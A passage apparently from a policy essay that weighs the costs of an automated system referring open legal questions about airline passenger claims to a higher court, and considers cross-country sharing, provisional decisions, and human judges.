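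Referring all 24 questions would cost about €767,000. If the machine had a 20 percent chance of being wrong on each, the references would prevent expected errors of about €299,000 over three years, which is less than they cost. But the system decides 600,000 claims in that time, so the references would cost about €1.28 a claim, and a legislature could reasonably decide that equal treatment is worth that. The court would still have to agree to take 24 more questions.

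Sharing references between countries would make them worthwhile at lower levels of doubt. If 27 national systems each had 83 claims a year on the same point, the total would be 2,241, and a single reference would be worthwhile whenever doubt exceeded about 5 percent.

If no other country has the question, the system could decide the claims provisionally and keep a count of them. After three years, a referral could correct 249 old claims as well as protect 249 future ones, so it would be worthwhile above about 26 percent doubt instead of 51 percent. Rare questions would eventually be answered, though the first passengers might wait more than four years.

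A legislature could also provide that the passenger wins whenever the system finds a question open but does not refer it. Airlines would then pay some claims they did not owe. But they have lawyers and many similar cases, so they could take the question to court if it mattered enough, which a single passenger would rarely do.

The remaining claims could go to a human judge, who would be free to refer the question or decide it herself. On a close question, she might be no more likely than the machine to reach the same answer as the higher court. Posner, the law professor who compared AI with human judges, would still prefer her. He said of close calls in his 2026 lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."
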